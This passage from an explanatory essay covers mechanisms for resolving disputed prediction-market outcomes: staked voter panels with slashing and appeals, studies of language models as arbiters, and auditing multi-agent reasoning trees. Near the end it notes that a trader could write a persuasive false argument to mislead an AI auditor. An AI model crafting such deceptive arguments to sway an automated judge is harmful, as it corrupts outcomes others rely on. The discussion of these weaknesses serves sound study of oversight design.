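This approach works for the shipping program only if the specification is precise. A reviewer who has found the fault can give the referee a single cross-border order that produces the wrong charge. If the specification is a precise formula, the referee can calculate the right charge and compare, so the other four reviewers' approval doesn't matter. But if the specification allows "a reasonable handling fee", the reviewers may disagree about whether $15 is reasonable while agreeing on the order, the charge and the wording. No earlier step then contains a mistake that a machine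 could detect. The same is true of the market on Zelensky's suit, where the only disputed step was the original question.

A refereed computation can show that a particular AI model answered "Yes" when given a particular file, but not that "Yes" is the right answer. It would let a client use an AI arbiter without trusting the company that runs it.

### Appeal to a higher tier

For questions that need interpretation, a mechanism can let a more trusted authority review disputed votes. In the design by Liu and colleagues, second-tier review begins when someone posts a bond and appeals a verdict.

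The threat of slashing works only if enough stake is at risk, so the protocol applies an admission rule before each vote. If G is the estimated gain from a false outcome and α is the share of the stake that controls the vote, the protocol accepts the market only when voters commit at least

G/α.

At UMA's 65% threshold, a market where a false outcome could bring in $1 million needs $1.54 million in total stake. Whoever forces that outcome then risks at least $1 million. The shipping program would need $2,000 under a bare majority.

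Voters may commit the same tokens to several markets at once, so one deposit could be counted more than once. The protocol therefore divides each market's requirement among its voters in proportion to their commitments and checks that nobody's total exceeds their stake. For example, a voter with $1,000 staked could be the sole backer of one market that requires $600, but not of two.

Traders receive their money as soon as the vote is decided, while the voters' stake stays locked for a review period. The second tier can punish voters and compensate traders, but it doesn't reverse the outcome. If the panel wrongly approved the shipping program, the programmer would keep the $1,000, and the voters who approved it would compensate the client.

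The earlier figure of at most about $120 in rewards for 99% of accepted markets comes from a simulation based on 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets and UMA's actual stakes. In 24 of those markets, the required stake exceeded everything UMA's voters had. The baseline assumes that checking costs a voter $1 on average, or five minutes at $12 an hour. Even the high-cost case allows only about 20 minutes. That may be enough to see that somebody proposed an outcome too early, but not to study a disputed peace agreement.

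Rewards are also low because one or a few large holders can often supply all the stake a market needs. That much stake makes bribery expensive but does little to improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues assume that anyone who makes the effort to check learns the correct outcome. If a single large voter is right only 80% of the time, one verdict in five will be false even without an attack, and the second tier will take stake from a voter who made an honest mistake.

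The security proof also assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated result in time and that the second tier always rules correctly. If the second tier punishes a false vote only with probability c, the required stake rises to G/(αc), by the same reasoning as for the expert's checks. At c = 0.8, the shipping program would need $2,500. Liu and colleagues leave out ambiguous markets, where slashing would punish voters for defensible opinions. The second tier also becomes a target for bribery, since its rulings decide who loses their stake.

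### AI models as arbiters

Human review takes time and money, so researchers have tested whether language models could decide disputes instead. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since been settled. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. Wen and colleagues asked each model three times and took its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's outcome in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, GPT-4o in 78.4% and a search version of GPT-4o in 71.4%.

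This measures agreement with UMA, not accuracy. If UMA's voters upheld a false outcome, a model that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong. Wen and colleagues don't break down the 27 disputes on which DeepSeek and UMA differed, so we can't tell which was right, or whether these were the markets with ambiguous wording, where a second opinion would matter most. The result does suggest that a model can resolve most disputes much as token holders do, at far lower cost and without a bet on the outcome.

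Models were much worse at predicting which markets would end in dispute. Given only a market's rules and dates, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A platform therefore can't rely on a model's reading of the rules to send difficult markets to people in advance.

Agreement among the models after they have seen the evidence is a better guide. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested this on 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi. The panel was DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text of the thesis and GPT-4o in the tables. For each question, all three read the same file of up to ten web sources.

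The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, a majority vote of the three models 82.9%, and a vote weighted by confidence 83.4%. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so by the earlier formula the three models were worth about 1.4 independent votes.

Kota then sorted the questions by whether the models agreed and how confident they were:

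| Models' answers | Questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| Unanimous, lower average confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.8% |

If the panel decided only the high-confidence questions, it would make about 12 mistakes. People would decide the other 626 questions, more than half of the total, including about 191 that the panel would have gotten wrong. If people were right 95% of the time, the whole system would be about 96% accurate. Kota didn't test the system with human arbiters and set the confidence threshold using the same questions, so accuracy on new ones could be lower.

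This routing misses cases where all three models are confidently wrong for the same reason. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but all ten sources were old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of later reports as evidence that it hadn't. Another asked whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The models concluded that the cuts would probably be large enough but answered "No" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Accuracy was 93% on sports but only 66% on cryptocurrency and 58% on companies. Kota suggests taking prices directly from data services and letting models answer that the evidence is insufficient, which would send more of these cases to people.

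In a separate test, the models read one another's reasoning before a final vote, and accuracy was only 76.1%. Discussion changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. When all three models agreed before any discussion, they were right 80% of the time in this test and 88% in the other, so most of the gap between the tests existed before the models read one another's answers. Kota concludes that confident models talked others out of correct answers, but the thesis's counts don't support this as the main cause, and the test provides little evidence about whether discussion does harm.

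### Auditing the reasons instead of counting the votes

If four reviewers approve the shipping program and the fifth points to a faulty cross-border order, the program passes the vote four to one. A client who read the reasons would check that order first. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. Their system, AgentAuditor, splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree that branches where agents disagree. At each branch, a separate language model reads what the agents agreed on up to that point and the next few steps on each side, then picks the better-supported side. Yang and colleagues also trained this model on cases chosen to stop it from simply following the larger group.

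Across four multi-agent systems and four sets of questions, auditing was about three percentage points more accurate than majority voting. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, AgentAuditor picked the right answer 65% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 7% for a language model that judged the complete answers. On competition problems, the figures were 82% and 73%, though these probably rest on very few problems.

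Auditing also overturned 2.7% of correct majorities in school mathematics. Given the 65% recovery rate, it improves accuracy there only if the majority is wrong on more than about 4% of the questions that at least one agent gets right. The gains were smaller with better models. The strongest one tested, which has only seven billion parameters, gained 0.4 to 0.7 points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help when every agent makes the same mistake, as in Kota's question about the share index.

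The procedure resembles a refereed computation in that both look for the point where two sides diverge. But a referee who redoes a multiplication can be certain of the answer, while an AI auditor only gives another opinion and may share the majority's blind spots. The tests covered mathematics and general knowledge, and nobody in them was trying to mislead the auditor. In a disputed market, a trader could write a persuasive argument for the false side, and the auditor would have to recognise it as wrong.

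### What the client still has to supply

Each of these defences needs something that the panel can't provide: known answers, a question that a machine can settle, or a judge whom the client trusts more than the voters. The client saves by using that outside check on only some cases. If an expert has to examine every shipping program, the client doesn't need a panel. If the expert re-examines a little over a third of them, and reviewers risk $1,000 each, buying three votes is no longer profitable. The saving shrinks as more cases go to the expert, and Kota's rule would send 53% of cases to people. An expert who takes bribes can undo the protection altogether.
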